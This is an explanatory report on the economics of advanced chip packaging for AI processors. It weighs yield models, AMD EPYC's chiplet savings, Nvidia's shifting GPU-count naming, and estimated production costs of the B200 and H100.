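# Whether advanced packaging makes AI compute cheaper or only makes chips bigger

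## What advanced packaging is and how to count a dollar of compute

Advanced packaging is a set of manufacturing methods for joining several pieces of silicon inside one housing, with wiring much denser than a circuit board allows. Nvidia, AMD and Google rely on it for the processors that train and run AI models, and the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC does much of the work. It has made single AI chips far more powerful, but there are two rival answers to whether it has also made computation cheaper.

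One answer is that packaging lowers the cost of computation. In *Chiplet and advanced packaging for AI chips*, written for the research firm DIGITIMES, Chen (2025) argues that advanced manufacturing processes keep getting more expensive while their direct performance gains shrink, so the industry is turning to packaging as the cost-effective way forward. The other answer is that packaging mostly puts more silicon in one place and the price rises roughly in proportion, so a chip with two processors costs about twice as much as a chip with one.

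*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips assembled from several pieces, says that earlier papers often mention lower cost but rarely demonstrate it with numbers against a single large piece of silicon. Part of the disagreement arises because people can divide the same chip's speed by different dollar amounts and reach opposite conclusions.

### From wafer to package

Chipmakers print circuits onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and saw it into rectangles called dies. Dust and process faults ruin some dies, and the share that works is called the die yield. A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. A chip is the complete package the customer buys, with everything in it. A chiplet is a die designed to share a package with other dies.

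For a long time, the obvious way to build a bigger processor was to print a bigger die. That stops at the reticle limit. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate (the mask, or reticle) onto one small field of the wafer, then steps along and repeats. According to van Gerven (2024), in *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*, the standard field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, which makes 858 square millimetres. AI processors are already there. Liu and Wong, in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, a 2024 article by TSMC's chairman and its chief scientist, round the limit to about 800 square millimetres and observe that typical GPUs for AI training have reached it. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, began as a part for video games and is now the main type of AI processor.)

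The limit can also fall. The newest machines from ASML, the Dutch lithography company, print finer detail but over a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the old size. All About Industries' *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* describes ASML's work with chipmakers on larger masks that would bring back dies of about 800 square millimetres. Without larger masks, designers have to stitch two exposures together to make a full-sized die on these machines.

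There are three ways to put more silicon in a chip than one exposure can print.

The most common form of advanced packaging sets dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, that carries the wiring between them. TSMC's version is CoWoS, which according to Liu and Wong can hold up to six reticle fields of processor dies plus a dozen stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper GPUs, which were widely used in the years before 2024, each have one processor die and six memory stacks on an interposer. So a chip with a single processor die may already depend on advanced packaging, and comparing one-die and two-die chips seldom isolates the effect of advanced packaging.

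Manufacturers can also stack dies, using metal-filled holes through the silicon to carry signals between them. Memory makers build HBM this way, and AMD's MI300A processor places nine compute dies on four base dies. The connections are shorter and far denser than on an interposer, but heat escapes less easily.

The last method, used by the American company Cerebras, is to leave the wafer whole. The largest square that fits in a 300-millimetre disc covers 45,000 square millimetres, more than fifty reticle fields. The machine still prints those fields one at a time, and the manufacturer must then run wires across the gaps where a saw would normally cut. This method has the same aim as other packaging methods, though it avoids the cutting that they have to undo.

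Liu and Wong forecast a GPU with more than a trillion transistors within a decade, about ten times as many as was typical when they wrote. They predict the chip's size but give no price. If it cost ten times as much, computation would be no cheaper than before.

### Which dollar

Announcements give peak compute per chip, which is the number of operations per second on the specification sheet. That figure doesn't account for cost, but three other measures do.

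Peak compute per dollar of production cost is the one closest to the engineering. Production cost leaves out the designer's research spending and profit. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) has a compact formula for a chip on an interposer, which in words comes to this:

package cost = [interposer cost ÷ interposer yield + the sum, over all dies, of (die cost ÷ die yield + bonding cost)] ÷ the product of the bonding yields

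The division at the end matters most. By the time a bond fails, the manufacturer has paid for everything inside the brackets, so one bad joint can mean scrapping good dies and a good interposer. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates packaging yield by multiplying the yields of two steps, bonding the chiplets to the interposer and bonding the interposer to the substrate beneath it. If those steps succeed 98 and 97 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent of packages work. In the two AI accelerator designs that *Monad* (2023) models, the interposer accounts for more than 15 per cent of fabrication cost if it holds only wires, and more than 30 per cent if it has circuits of its own.

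Price-performance usually means peak compute per dollar of purchase price. That price depends on what the seller can charge as well as what the chip costs to make, so a change in profit margin can hide a change in production cost or be mistaken for one.

Data centre operators should judge hardware by delivered compute per dollar of total cost of ownership. Delivered compute is the computation a chip performs on a real workload, which is always less than its peak because processors spend time waiting for data. Total cost of ownership is the price of the chip plus the cost of servers, networking, buildings and electricity over the hardware's life.

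An invented example shows how much these can differ. Chip A has one processor die and a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second. A good die costs $1,000, the memory $1,500, and the interposer and assembly $470. With a packaging yield of 99 per cent, each working chip costs $3,000 to make. It sells for $30,000, and its share of everything else in the data centre comes to $20,000 over its life. On real work it reaches 40 per cent of its peak.

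Chip B has two of the same dies and twice the memory. Its larger interposer and extra assembly cost $1,270, and packaging yield drops to 95 per cent, which brings the cost of a working chip to $6,600. The seller charges $60,000. Other lifetime costs are $36,000, slightly less than double, because one large package needs fewer boards and cables than two small ones. The two dies exchange data inside the package, so they spend less time waiting and B reaches 45 per cent of its peak.

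| Measure (trillion operations per second) | Chip A | Chip B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak compute per chip | 1,000 | 2,000 | up 100% |
| Peak compute per $1,000 of production cost | 333 | 303 | down 9% |
| Peak compute per $1,000 of purchase price | 33.3 | 33.3 | none |
| Delivered compute per $1,000 of total cost of ownership | 8.0 | 9.4 | up 17% |

Small changes to the assumptions reverse any of the last three rows. At a price of $50,000, B's price-performance rises by a fifth; at $70,000 it falls by a seventh. If B reached less than 38.4 per cent of its peak, it would deliver less compute per dollar than A. If the designer left the memory at A's level, B would cost about $5,000 to make and its peak compute per production dollar would rise by a fifth, but each die would then have half the memory, which might well reduce delivered compute. None of these changes affects the doubling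 in the first row, which is a good reason to distrust it as a guide to cost.

Nvidia has moved its sales pitch towards the last row. Its technical account of Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, describes modern AI workloads as limited by more than peak operations and treats the whole data centre as the unit of compute. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the company's claim that a Rubin rack produces tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, at about one-tenth of the cost of a Blackwell rack. This figure comes from the seller, and it is a poor measure of packaging because it also includes the effects of new transistors, number formats, memory, networking and software.

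### Choosing the comparison

Whether a package with several processor dies is cheaper depends on what it is compared with. There are two possible comparisons, and the reticle limit determines which one applies.

Suppose that each of the two dies in chip B measures 400 square millimetres, and that the designer could have used a single die of 800 square millimetres instead. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so say that a good one costs $3,000, against $2,000 for the two small dies together, and that the finished single-die chip costs $7,000 to make. At $6,600, chip B is 6 per cent cheaper than the single-die chip but 10 per cent more expensive than two separate copies of chip A.

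Now suppose each die measures 800 square millimetres. A single-die alternative would need 1,600, nearly twice what any machine can print in one exposure, so it can't be built. The designer could instead build two copies of chip A in separate packages, joined by a network. They cost $6,000 to make, less than B. Their lifetime cost is $100,000 and they deliver 800 trillion operations per second, while B costs $96,000 and delivers 900 trillion. B can now be justified only by what it saves outside the factory, in network equipment and waiting time.

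Published cost models mostly compare chiplets with a single larger die, which is the right comparison for small chips. In *Cost-Aware Exploration*, chiplets on an organic (resin-based) interposer become cheaper than a single die at between 178 and 479 square millimetres, depending on the manufacturing process. Those sizes are all well below the reticle limit, so the designer can choose either option. *Monad* compares three chiplets with one die three times the area of each. Once each chiplet exceeds 286 square millimetres, the single die would be larger than the standard reticle field, so any saving is measured against a chip no one could have bought. AI processors with two dies at the reticle limit are far past that point, so the savings from splitting a die, which are well documented for server processors, do not simply carry over to them.

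### What Nvidia calls a GPU

Many statistics about AI hardware come per GPU, and the word has changed its meaning more than once. With Hopper there was nothing to argue about: one processor die, one package, one GPU. Blackwell has two processor dies in a package, and Nvidia at first called the package a GPU. Its NVL72 rack takes its number from 72 packages, which hold 144 dies. (NVL stands for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.)

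In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the company's GTC conference that counting a package as one GPU "was wrong". According to the transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he said each die would from then on count as a GPU, however many shared a package. The coming Vera Rubin rack therefore became NVL144, although it had as many dies as the Blackwell rack. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* pointed out that the amount of silicon had hardly changed. Ten minutes later in the keynote, Huang said the optical links in a very large cluster would cost $6,000 and use 180 watts per GPU. He did not say whether he meant a die or a package, which changes the figures per die by a factor of two.

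Nvidia applied the new rule to at least one Blackwell product. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* explains that the 16 in the server platform's name is the number of dies. Nvidia now says the HGX B300 has eight GPUs.

By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting GPUs by package. The rack announced as NVL144 is now Vera Rubin NVL72, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* confirms that the number refers to 72 packages of two dies each. The 8 in the smaller HGX Rubin NVL8 also counts packages. Nvidia then reused the old names with new meanings. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) explains the current scheme for Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, and heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) records what NVL576 used to mean.

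| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | Vera Rubin: one rack, 72 packages, 144 dies | Rubin Ultra: one rack, 144 packages |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra: one rack, 144 packages, 576 dies | Rubin Ultra: eight racks, 576 packages |

Mixing per-package and per-die figures can badly distort a trend line. Nvidia lists Blackwell at 10 quadrillion operations per second for running models in its four-bit number format, and Rubin at 50. Both figures are per package, and both packages have two compute dies, so the gain is fivefold by either count. Someone who compared Blackwell's figure per package with Rubin's per die would find a 2.5-fold gain, and the reverse mistake would give a tenfold gain. None of the fivefold gain comes from adding compute dies, since the number stayed the same. Nvidia did add a second compute die between Hopper and Blackwell, so a per-GPU series counts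 that die as progress unless someone corrects for it.

Nvidia planned Rubin Ultra with four dies in a package. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relays a report that manufacturing problems made the company go back to two. Schilling (2026), in *Probleme beim Packaging*, traces the report to the research firm SemiAnalysis and gives package warping as the suspected cause. Nvidia had not commented when he wrote. If the report is right and the rack keeps its 144 packages, it will hold 288 dies instead of 576, but its official GPU count will stay the same.

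## AMD's EPYC processors and the savings from splitting a die

The best evidence that splitting a die saves money comes from server processors, not AI chips. In 2017 AMD released EPYC, a line of general-purpose server processors (CPUs) with up to 32 cores. For comparison, AMD calculated that a single die with all 32 cores would measure 777 square millimetres. That is close to the reticle limit but within it, so a factory could have made such a die.

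AMD instead put four identical eight-core dies of 213 square millimetres each in one package. Together they cover 852 square millimetres, about 10 per cent more than the single die. Swaminathan (2022) explains in *The next frontier* that splitting adds area because every die needs its own test circuits, power management and interface to the other dies. In a passage quoted by The Next Platform, AMD still put the cost of the four-die design at about 59 per cent of the single-die version's.

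The 41 per cent saving is AMD's own estimate, presented at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, and reported in TechPowerUp's *AMD Defends MCM Approach for Building 32-core EPYC* (2017). AMD engineers discussed the design again in *Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design* (Naffziger, Beck and colleagues, 2021). A later AMD paper, Loh and Swaminathan's *The Next Era for Chiplet Innovation*, rounds the saving to about 40 per cent. The estimate is based on AMD's internal yield model and historical defect data, and nobody ever built the 777-square-millimetre chip. It is unclear which costs the figure covers. The Next Platform refers to the "final cost" of the design, but 3D InCites describes a saving in total die cost, which would exclude the package.

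### Where the saving comes from

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random. One defect can ruin 777 square millimetres of silicon if the die is large, but only 213 if it is small. Most chip cost models, *Chiplet Actuary* among them, estimate die yield with this formula:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

Y is the die yield, A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. The parameter α describes how much the defects cluster. A lower α means they cluster more, which leaves more dies without defects.

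AMD's die areas are roughly 8 and 2.2 square centimetres. With a defect density D of 0.1 per square centimetre and a clustering parameter α of 3, A·D/α is 0.267 for the large die, so its yield is 1.267^(−3), or about 49 per cent. For the small die, A·D/α is 0.073 and the yield is about 81 per cent. The factory therefore processes 8 ÷ 0.49 = 16.3 square centimetres of silicon for each good large die. Four good small dies, with a total area of 8.8 square centimetres, require 8.8 ÷ 0.81 = 10.9 square centimetres. Before packaging, the silicon for the four small dies costs about 67 per cent as much as the silicon for the large one.

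The saving depends on testing the dies before assembly, so that the manufacturer can discard a bad die without discarding good ones. If AMD had packaged four small dies untested, the chance that all four worked would have been 0.81 to the fourth power, or 43 per cent, which is lower than the yield of the single large die.

The result also depends heavily on the defect density:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of one 8 cm² die | Yield of each 2.2 cm² die | Silicon cost after splitting (single die = 1) |
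|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86% | 96% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 90% | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 49% | 81% | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 28% | 66% | 0.46 |
| 0.35 | 14% | 50% | 0.30 |

With AMD's exact areas, the formula gives 0.59 at a defect density of about 0.13. *Chiplet Actuary* uses densities of 0.13 and 0.12 for two processes that had recently entered mass production, so AMD's figure is believable for die cost alone. It would be harder to believe if it also included the extra packaging.

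### Using two manufacturing processes

AMD's next generation added a saving largely unrelated to defects. Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. *Scaling costs tip balance toward chiplets for AMD server processors* (Edwards, 2020) summarises a 2020 talk in which AMD's Samuel Naffziger said that the price of a square millimetre of silicon had almost doubled between 14 and 7 nanometres. He expected 5-nanometre silicon to cost nearly two and a half times as much as 14-nanometre silicon.

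Cores shrink on a newer process, which can justify its higher price, but the circuits that connect a processor to memory and other devices hardly shrink at all. Cores took up only 56 per cent of the area of the existing EPYC dies, so moving everything to 7 nanometres would have meant paying the higher price for a lot of circuitry that gained almost nothing. AMD instead put the cores on small 7-nanometre dies and the memory and input/output circuits on one larger die made with an older process (14 nanometres according to Edwards, 12 according to Loh and Swaminathan). Cores then filled 86 per cent of the 7-nanometre dies.

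As a rough illustration, suppose a 14-nanometre design has 56 units of area for cores and 44 for everything else, and that moving to 7 nanometres halves the area of the cores, leaves the rest unchanged and doubles the price per unit of area. A chip made entirely at 7 nanometres then costs (28 + 44) × 2 = 144. If only the cores move and the rest stays at 14 nanometres, the cost is 28 × 2 + 44 = 100, which is 31 per cent less even if every die works.

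AMD's comparison combines this effect with the gain in yield. Edwards reports that a 48-core single die at 7 nanometres would have cost twice as much as the mixed design, and that even at 16 cores the mixed design cost about 60 per cent as much as a single die. AMD considered a 64-core single die impossible to make. *Enabling the Transition to Heterogeneous Integration* (Black, 2021), a slide deck for AMD, shows the same comparison. Its chart, sourced to "AMD internal estimates", plots die cost, so these ratios leave out packaging too.

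Splitting the die also let AMD use one design in many products. The eight-core die in the first EPYC also went into desktop processors. In the second generation, AMD could leave some of the core dies out of a package and sell a cheaper model. Swaminathan adds that AMD can pick out the fastest dies and assemble them into a premium processor. An AI chip company that sells nearly all of its dies in one large configuration has less to gain from these advantages than a company with a wide range of products.

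### What packaging takes back

Splitting a die creates new costs, and *Chiplet Actuary* calculates them separately from the cost of the silicon. For dies on an interposer, its formula is:

packaging cost = raw package + interposer × (1/(y₁·y₂ⁿ·y₃) − 1) + substrate × (1/y₃ − 1) + good dies × (1/(y₂ⁿ·y₃) − 1)

Here y₁ is the yield of the interposer, y₂ is the chance that one die bonds to it successfully, n is the number of dies, and y₃ is the chance that the interposer bonds successfully to the substrate below. The raw package term is the cost of materials. The other terms are the cost of waste, and the last of them covers good dies lost in failed packages.

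Suppose each of the four dies in the worked example bonds successfully 99 per cent of the time, and the interposer bonds to the substrate 98 per cent of the time. Then 94 per cent of packages work, and the good dies wasted in the rest add about 6 per cent to the cost of the dies, equivalent to 0.7 square centimetres of silicon. Splitting the die saved 5.4 square centimetres, which leaves 4.7 to cover the interposer and anything else the new package needs that an ordinary one does not.

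The dollar value of this saving depends on the process. *CATCH*, a later cost model by Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), uses silicon prices of $0.25 per square millimetre at 5 nanometres, $0.13 at 7 and $0.056 at 12. At those prices, 4.7 square centimetres are worth about $118, $61 and $26. The interposer costs about the same whichever process the dies on top of it use. A $50 interposer would therefore leave a good saving at 5 nanometres and little at 7, but would make the split chip more expensive than the single die at 12.

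*Chiplet Actuary* finds the same pattern with its own data. Following EPYC, it assumes that interfaces take up 10 per cent of each die. At 14 nanometres, better yield saves up to 35 per cent, but interfaces and packaging add more than 25 per cent on an ordinary organic substrate and more than 50 per cent with an interposer, so the interposer cancels the saving. For a 900-square-millimetre chip at 7 nanometres, packaging with an interposer accounts for about half of the cost. At 5 nanometres, defects alone make up more than half the cost of an 800-square-millimetre single-die chip, and splitting it clearly saves money. Splitting saves money only when die defects cost more than all of the packaging, which is not the case for small chips or for chips made on old processes or processes with very few defects.

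*Chiplet Actuary* also checks AMD's numbers for the 7-nanometre generation. Its die costs are close to AMD's, with savings of up to 50 per cent, but according to the paper, AMD left out the cost of packaging the dies together. For a 16-core processor, packaging makes up 30 per cent of the total cost. If that share applies to the 16-core chip in AMD's comparison, whose dies cost 0.60 times as much as the single die, the finished chip would cost about 0.86 times as much as the unpackaged single die. The single die needs a package too, so the true saving would be somewhat more than 14 per cent, but well under 40.

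Design costs can outweigh the savings from splitting a die when a product sells in small numbers. *Chiplet Actuary* splits an 800-square-millimetre design at 5 nanometres into two chiplets, each with its own masks and design work. At 500,000 units, the one-off costs of designing and preparing the chiplets come to 36 per cent, and the split design starts to pay back only at two million. The first EPYC largely avoided this problem because its four dies were identical.

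CATCH, by Graening, Talukdar and co-authors, favours much finer splitting than *Chiplet Actuary*, which concludes that two or three chiplets are usually enough. CATCH describes *Chiplet Actuary* as thorough on design costs but less detailed on the cost of making each unit. Its own model adds the costs of testing, time on the bonding machines, silicon wasted at the wafer's edge and dies that fill the lithography field badly. It divides an 800-square-millimetre processor into between 4 and 64 identical chiplets. The cheapest version at 3 nanometres has nine chiplets of 88 square millimetres. At 40 nanometres it has four of 200, the smallest number in the range, so using fewer might have been cheaper still.

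Much of this disagreement probably comes from the assumed defect density. CATCH uses 0.5 per square centimetre for a mature process, about four times the values in *Chiplet Actuary*'s check of AMD. It then assumes that a defect matters in only 70 per cent of the area at 3 nanometres, which brings the effective density down to 0.35. At that density, shown in the last row of the table above, only 14 per cent of the large dies work, so almost any split looks good by comparison. A company that knows its own defect density should put that figure in before trusting either paper's advice on the number of chiplets.

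### How much carries over to AI chips

AMD connected the dies in these EPYC processors through an ordinary organic substrate, without needing an interposer. An organic substrate is cheap but has room for relatively few wires. Loh and Swaminathan say that such links carry a few tens of gigabytes per second, while memory inside the package needs hundreds. The slower links are enough for CPU cores because the cores exchange fairly little data. *Chiplet Actuary* concludes that the largest high-performance chips need more connections than an organic substrate can provide and have to use more expensive kinds of packaging. So the clearest savings on record come from a cheaper kind of packaging than the one AI chips use.

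However, most large AI chips already have an interposer or something like it for their memory, so a designer who splits the processor die pays only for a larger interposer and more bonds. *Chiplet Actuary* compares its split designs with a single die that has no interposer, so its results probably overstate the extra packaging cost of splitting an AI chip.

Graening, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Performance Co-Optimization for the Chiplet Era*, come closer to the right comparison. Every version of their simulated system includes high-bandwidth memory. The version with a single processor die costs the most at every size they try. For the smallest system, the cheapest design stacks two dies, because assembling more pieces costs more than it saves. They also find organic substrates cheaper than silicon ones. CATCH finds the opposite for its own processor, mainly because the circuits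 that drive an organic substrate's wider-spaced connections take up more room on the dies and carry less data. The cheapest package therefore depends on how much data the dies have to exchange, which is a lot in AI chips.

#### Faulty cores

Splitting a die improves yield less for a GPU. A GPU contains many copies of the same core, so its maker can switch off a faulty one and still sell the die. Loh and Swaminathan note that their illustrative yield curves leave out this kind of repair, and so does the worked example above.

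The formula can include repair if A covers only the part of the die where a defect is fatal. Suppose switching off a core rescues the die from any defect in half of its area. This is equivalent to halving the defect density, so the second row of the table applies and the saving on silicon falls from 33 to 16 per cent. If the maker can rescue the die from defects in four-fifths of its area, the first row applies and the saving is 2 per cent, which almost any extra packaging cost would exceed.

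Those fractions are invented, and the silicon used for spare cores costs money. But they show why AMD's 41 per cent saving is a poor guide to GPUs. A large GPU die with spare cores can still be sold with some defects, so splitting it would save less than splitting a die that a single defect makes unusable.

#### The cost of links between dies

A signal that leaves a die travels further, through larger connections, and usually shares a narrower path. AMD (2024) lists slower communication that uses more power among the drawbacks of chiplets, in a white paper that otherwise promotes them. Sudarshan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CarbonPATH* that the extra energy use lasts as long as the chip is in use, so a chip that is cheaper to make may cost more to run.

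*A Performance Analysis of Chiplet-Based Systems* (Mallya, Strikos and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study from Chalmers University of Technology, measures how much speed a processor loses when its die is split. It compares a 16-core processor on one die with the same processor split into four chiplets on an interposer, using eight mixes of demanding programs. The split version averaged 58 per cent of the single die's performance, ranging from 43 to 75 per cent, and messages took 3.7 times as long to arrive. Performance fell as the number of chiplets rose, from 76 per cent of the single die's with two chiplets to 44 per cent with eight.

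Using *Chiplet Actuary*, Mallya and her co-authors estimate that full-sized split chips cost about 55 per cent as much as the single-die versions. Because performance also falls, to 58 per cent, performance per dollar of production cost rises by only about 5 per cent. The result could be much worse for a data centre. If chips make up half of the total cost of ownership and the buyer gets the whole saving, total cost falls only to 77.5 per cent of what it was, so each dollar buys 25 per cent less work.

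Better design recovers most of the loss. When each chiplet had its own private cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data), performance rose to 89 per cent of the single die's. An interposer with some active circuits to speed up the links brought it to 97 per cent, though such interposers cost more. The 58 per cent figure may also be pessimistic, because Mallya and colleagues deliberately simulated processors with undersized caches to put more pressure on memory, and each chiplet was a quarter of the size of a real one.

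The loss also varies a great deal between programs. In *A Performance Model for Disintegrated Manycores*, Li, Jeffrey and Enright Jerger estimate the increase in a program's running time by multiplying the share of time its cores spend waiting on the network by the proportional increase in message delay. That share, adjusted for time spent waiting for other threads, is 0.11 for a test program called Water and 0.61 for one called Ocean. Doubling the message delay would therefore lengthen Water's running time by about 11 per cent and Ocean's by about 61 per cent.

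They then combine this rule with *Chiplet Actuary*'s costs for a 64-core processor. On an organic package, performance per dollar ranges from 1.18 times that of the single die to less than 0.92 times, depending on the program and the split. It varies much less with an interposer, because the links are faster but the package offsets more of the saving. Splits into two or four chiplets improve performance per dollar for all three programs, but only slightly, and the performance model has an average error of 5.4 per cent.

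These results are all for CPUs, and AI workloads may lose less performance. Much of the work in an AI model is multiplying large matrices, which software can divide into blocks. CarbonPATH assumes that each chiplet works on its own blocks and sends its results to another die at the end. This traffic is easier to plan for than the scattered memory requests of sixteen unrelated programs. The CPU studies cannot establish how much performance a real AI chip loses, which depends on the speed of its links and the skill of its programmers.

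### A saving that comes once

Even where splitting a die cuts costs, a company cannot get the same saving every year, because each further split saves less. In the worked example, two dies bring silicon cost down to 0.82 of the single die's, four to 0.67 and eight to 0.60. Even if every die worked, the cost would be 0.54, because the factory would still have to make all 8.8 square centimetres of silicon. Splitting beyond four dies can therefore save at most another 19 per cent, and would save less in practice because more dies need more interfaces and bonds. *Chiplet Actuary* reports the same decline for an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nanometres, where going from three chiplets to five reduces the cost of defects by less than 10 per cent.

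If the cost of silicon falls to 0.67 of its original level, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much silicon in working chips. Spread over five years, that would add roughly 8 per cent a year to the improvement in compute per dollar of silicon, and nothing after that.

The saving also shrinks as a process matures and its defect density falls. A new process starts with more defects, so splitting again saves a lot compared with making a single large die. But the previous product was already split, so splitting its successor keeps the cost lower without reducing it further.

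Keeping input and output circuits on an older process is a partial exception, because that saving grows as the newest process gets more expensive. But the saving is relative to a single die made entirely on the new process. AMD avoids the price increase on the input and output circuits but still pays it on the cores, which do the computing.

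## Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's TPU v7, with two large dies in place of one

AMD split a die that a factory could have made whole, whereas Nvidia built Blackwell from two dies that each fill the lithography field. Tirumala and Wong (2024), who presented the design for Nvidia at Hot Chips, called it "two reticle-limited GPUs merged into one". They explained that Nvidia fills the field before adding a second die because communication is faster and more efficient within a die than between dies. Nvidia's largest dies had been near the limit for years, at 815 square millimetres for Volta, 826 for Ampere and 814 for Hopper. Blackwell's two dies total more than 1,600 square millimetres, and the link between them carries 10 terabytes per second.

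Those earlier generations got most of their extra transistors from finer manufacturing processes. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) report in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* that Blackwell was the first data-centre GPU for which Nvidia did not move to a new process. TSMC's original 3-nanometre process had problems, so Nvidia stayed at 4 nanometres and had to double the amount of silicon.

If that account is right, the alternative to the second die was a single die on a better process, which would probably have been cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, uses median prices of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $17,500 for a 5-nanometre one (the family that includes Nvidia's 4-nanometre process). A second die doubles the cost of the silicon, while moving from 5 to 3 nanometres would raise it by about 14 per cent for a die of the same size at the same yield. The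 3-nanometre die would therefore need only about 14 per cent more peak compute to justify its price.

### What a B200 costs to make

The B200 is the standard version of Blackwell. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce* lists high-bandwidth memory as the largest cost, at $2,900. Packaging costs $1,100, packaging failures add about $1,000, and the two logic (processor) dies together cost only $900. Power delivery, the circuit board, final assembly and testing account for the remaining $500 or so.

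Nvidia doesn't publish these costs, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, draws a random value from each, adds up the cost and repeats this many times. The estimated cost of the whole chip is $5,700 to $7,300, excluding research, software, networking and Nvidia's profit.

The memory figure is the simplest. A B200 contains 192 gigabytes at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15, which makes $2,880.

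The packaging figure is less direct. The model takes the share of TSMC's revenue that comes from advanced packaging and attributes 70 to 85 per cent of that revenue to CoWoS. Nvidia has 63 to 70 per cent of CoWoS capacity, and the model multiplies Nvidia's share of revenue by up to 1.3 because its packages are probably more complex than average. It then divides the total by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. An error in any of these steps changes the estimated cost per chip, and the factor of up to 1.3 is a judgement that isn't based on a published figure.

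A failed package wastes its memory as well as its dies, so the model divides the cost of both by the packaging yield, which it puts between 65 and 95 per cent. With $3,800 of parts in each package, the cost of failures per working chip is:

$3,800 × (1/packaging yield − 1)

The loss comes to about $2,050 at a yield of 65 per cent, $1,000 at 79 per cent and $200 at 95 per cent. The published range is $420 to $1,700, which corresponds to yields of roughly 90 and 69 per cent. Memory accounts for about three-quarters of the loss.

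Yields have probably improved since Blackwell's early production. Epoch AI reports that a mask change fixed the worst problems by late 2024. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a newer version of CoWoS, and Epoch still assumes its yields are lower than the 95 to 99 per cent for CoWoS-S, which Hopper uses. Epoch also estimates that four chip designers used 98 to 99 per cent of all CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. When capacity is that tight, a failed package costs Nvidia more than the $3,800 of parts in it, because it also uses packaging capacity that could have gone to a chip selling for tens of thousands of dollars.

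### The price of the second die

The $900 for logic is easy to rebuild. Epoch AI uses a price of $17,000 for a wafer and a die yield of 40 to 70 per cent, most likely 60. The number of dies that fit on a wafer is approximately:

dies per wafer = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the round edge. With a usable diameter of 294 millimetres and a die of 800 square millimetres, the formula gives 85 − 23 = 62 dies. At $17,000 per wafer, each die costs $17,000 ÷ 62 = $274. With a yield of 60%, each working die costs $274 ÷ 0.6 = $457, so two cost $914.

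The second die costs as much as the first, whatever the yield, because it takes up the same area of wafer and has the same chance of a defect. The pair would cost about $1,370 at a yield of 40 per cent and about $780 at 70 per cent.

Smaller dies would not help Nvidia much either. If it divided the same silicon into pieces so small that every one worked, the logic would cost about $550 instead of $900, and failed packages would waste about $90 less silicon. The total saving of $440, or 7 per cent of the chip's cost, is an upper limit because it ignores the extra interfaces and bonds. The saving would disappear if the extra bonds reduced packaging yield from 79 to 72 per cent. EPYC's silicon was expensive compared with its package, but a bad bond in a B200 can also ruin the $2,900 of memory beside the dies.

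Nvidia can also sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists 132 of the 144 processing blocks on the H100 die as active in the main version of the chip.

### The H100 on the same basis

The H100, the main chip of the Hopper generation, has one die, which is nearly the same size as each of Blackwell's two dies and made on nearly the same process. Epoch AI estimates that the H200, an H100 with more and newer memory, costs $3,480 to produce, and that the extra memory accounts for about $1,000 of that. This implies that the H100 costs about $2,500 to produce.

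The parts add up to a similar amount. One die of 814 square millimetres costs about $470 at the wafer price and yield used for the B200. Eighty gigabytes of memory at $15 per gigabyte cost $1,200. For packaging, Epoch AI uses a figure of $12,000 per CoWoS-S wafer. About 27 interposers just large enough for the die and six memory stacks would fit on a wafer, so packaging costs $460 per good package. At a packaging yield of 97 per cent, failures add $50. The H100's "other parts" in the table are whatever remains of the $2,500.

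| Component | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $470 | $900 |
| Memory | $1,200 | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $460 | $1,100 |
| Packaging failures | $50 | $1,000 |
| Other parts | $320 | $500 |
| Total | $2,500 | $6,400 |

The H100 column is rough, since its memory would cost $800 at $10 per gigabyte and $1,600 at $20. The packaging figures also come from different methods. Sizing the B200's interposer the same way as the H100's would give $1,300 to $1,600 instead of $1,100, so the table, if anything, makes the B200 look a little too cheap.

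The second die accounts for only $430 of the extra $3,900. Packaging and packaging failures add nearly $1,600, though some of that pays for attaching more memory. Epoch AI estimates that, across the industry, memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Logic stayed at 13 to 14 per cent, even as Nvidia's sales moved from one-die to two-die chips.

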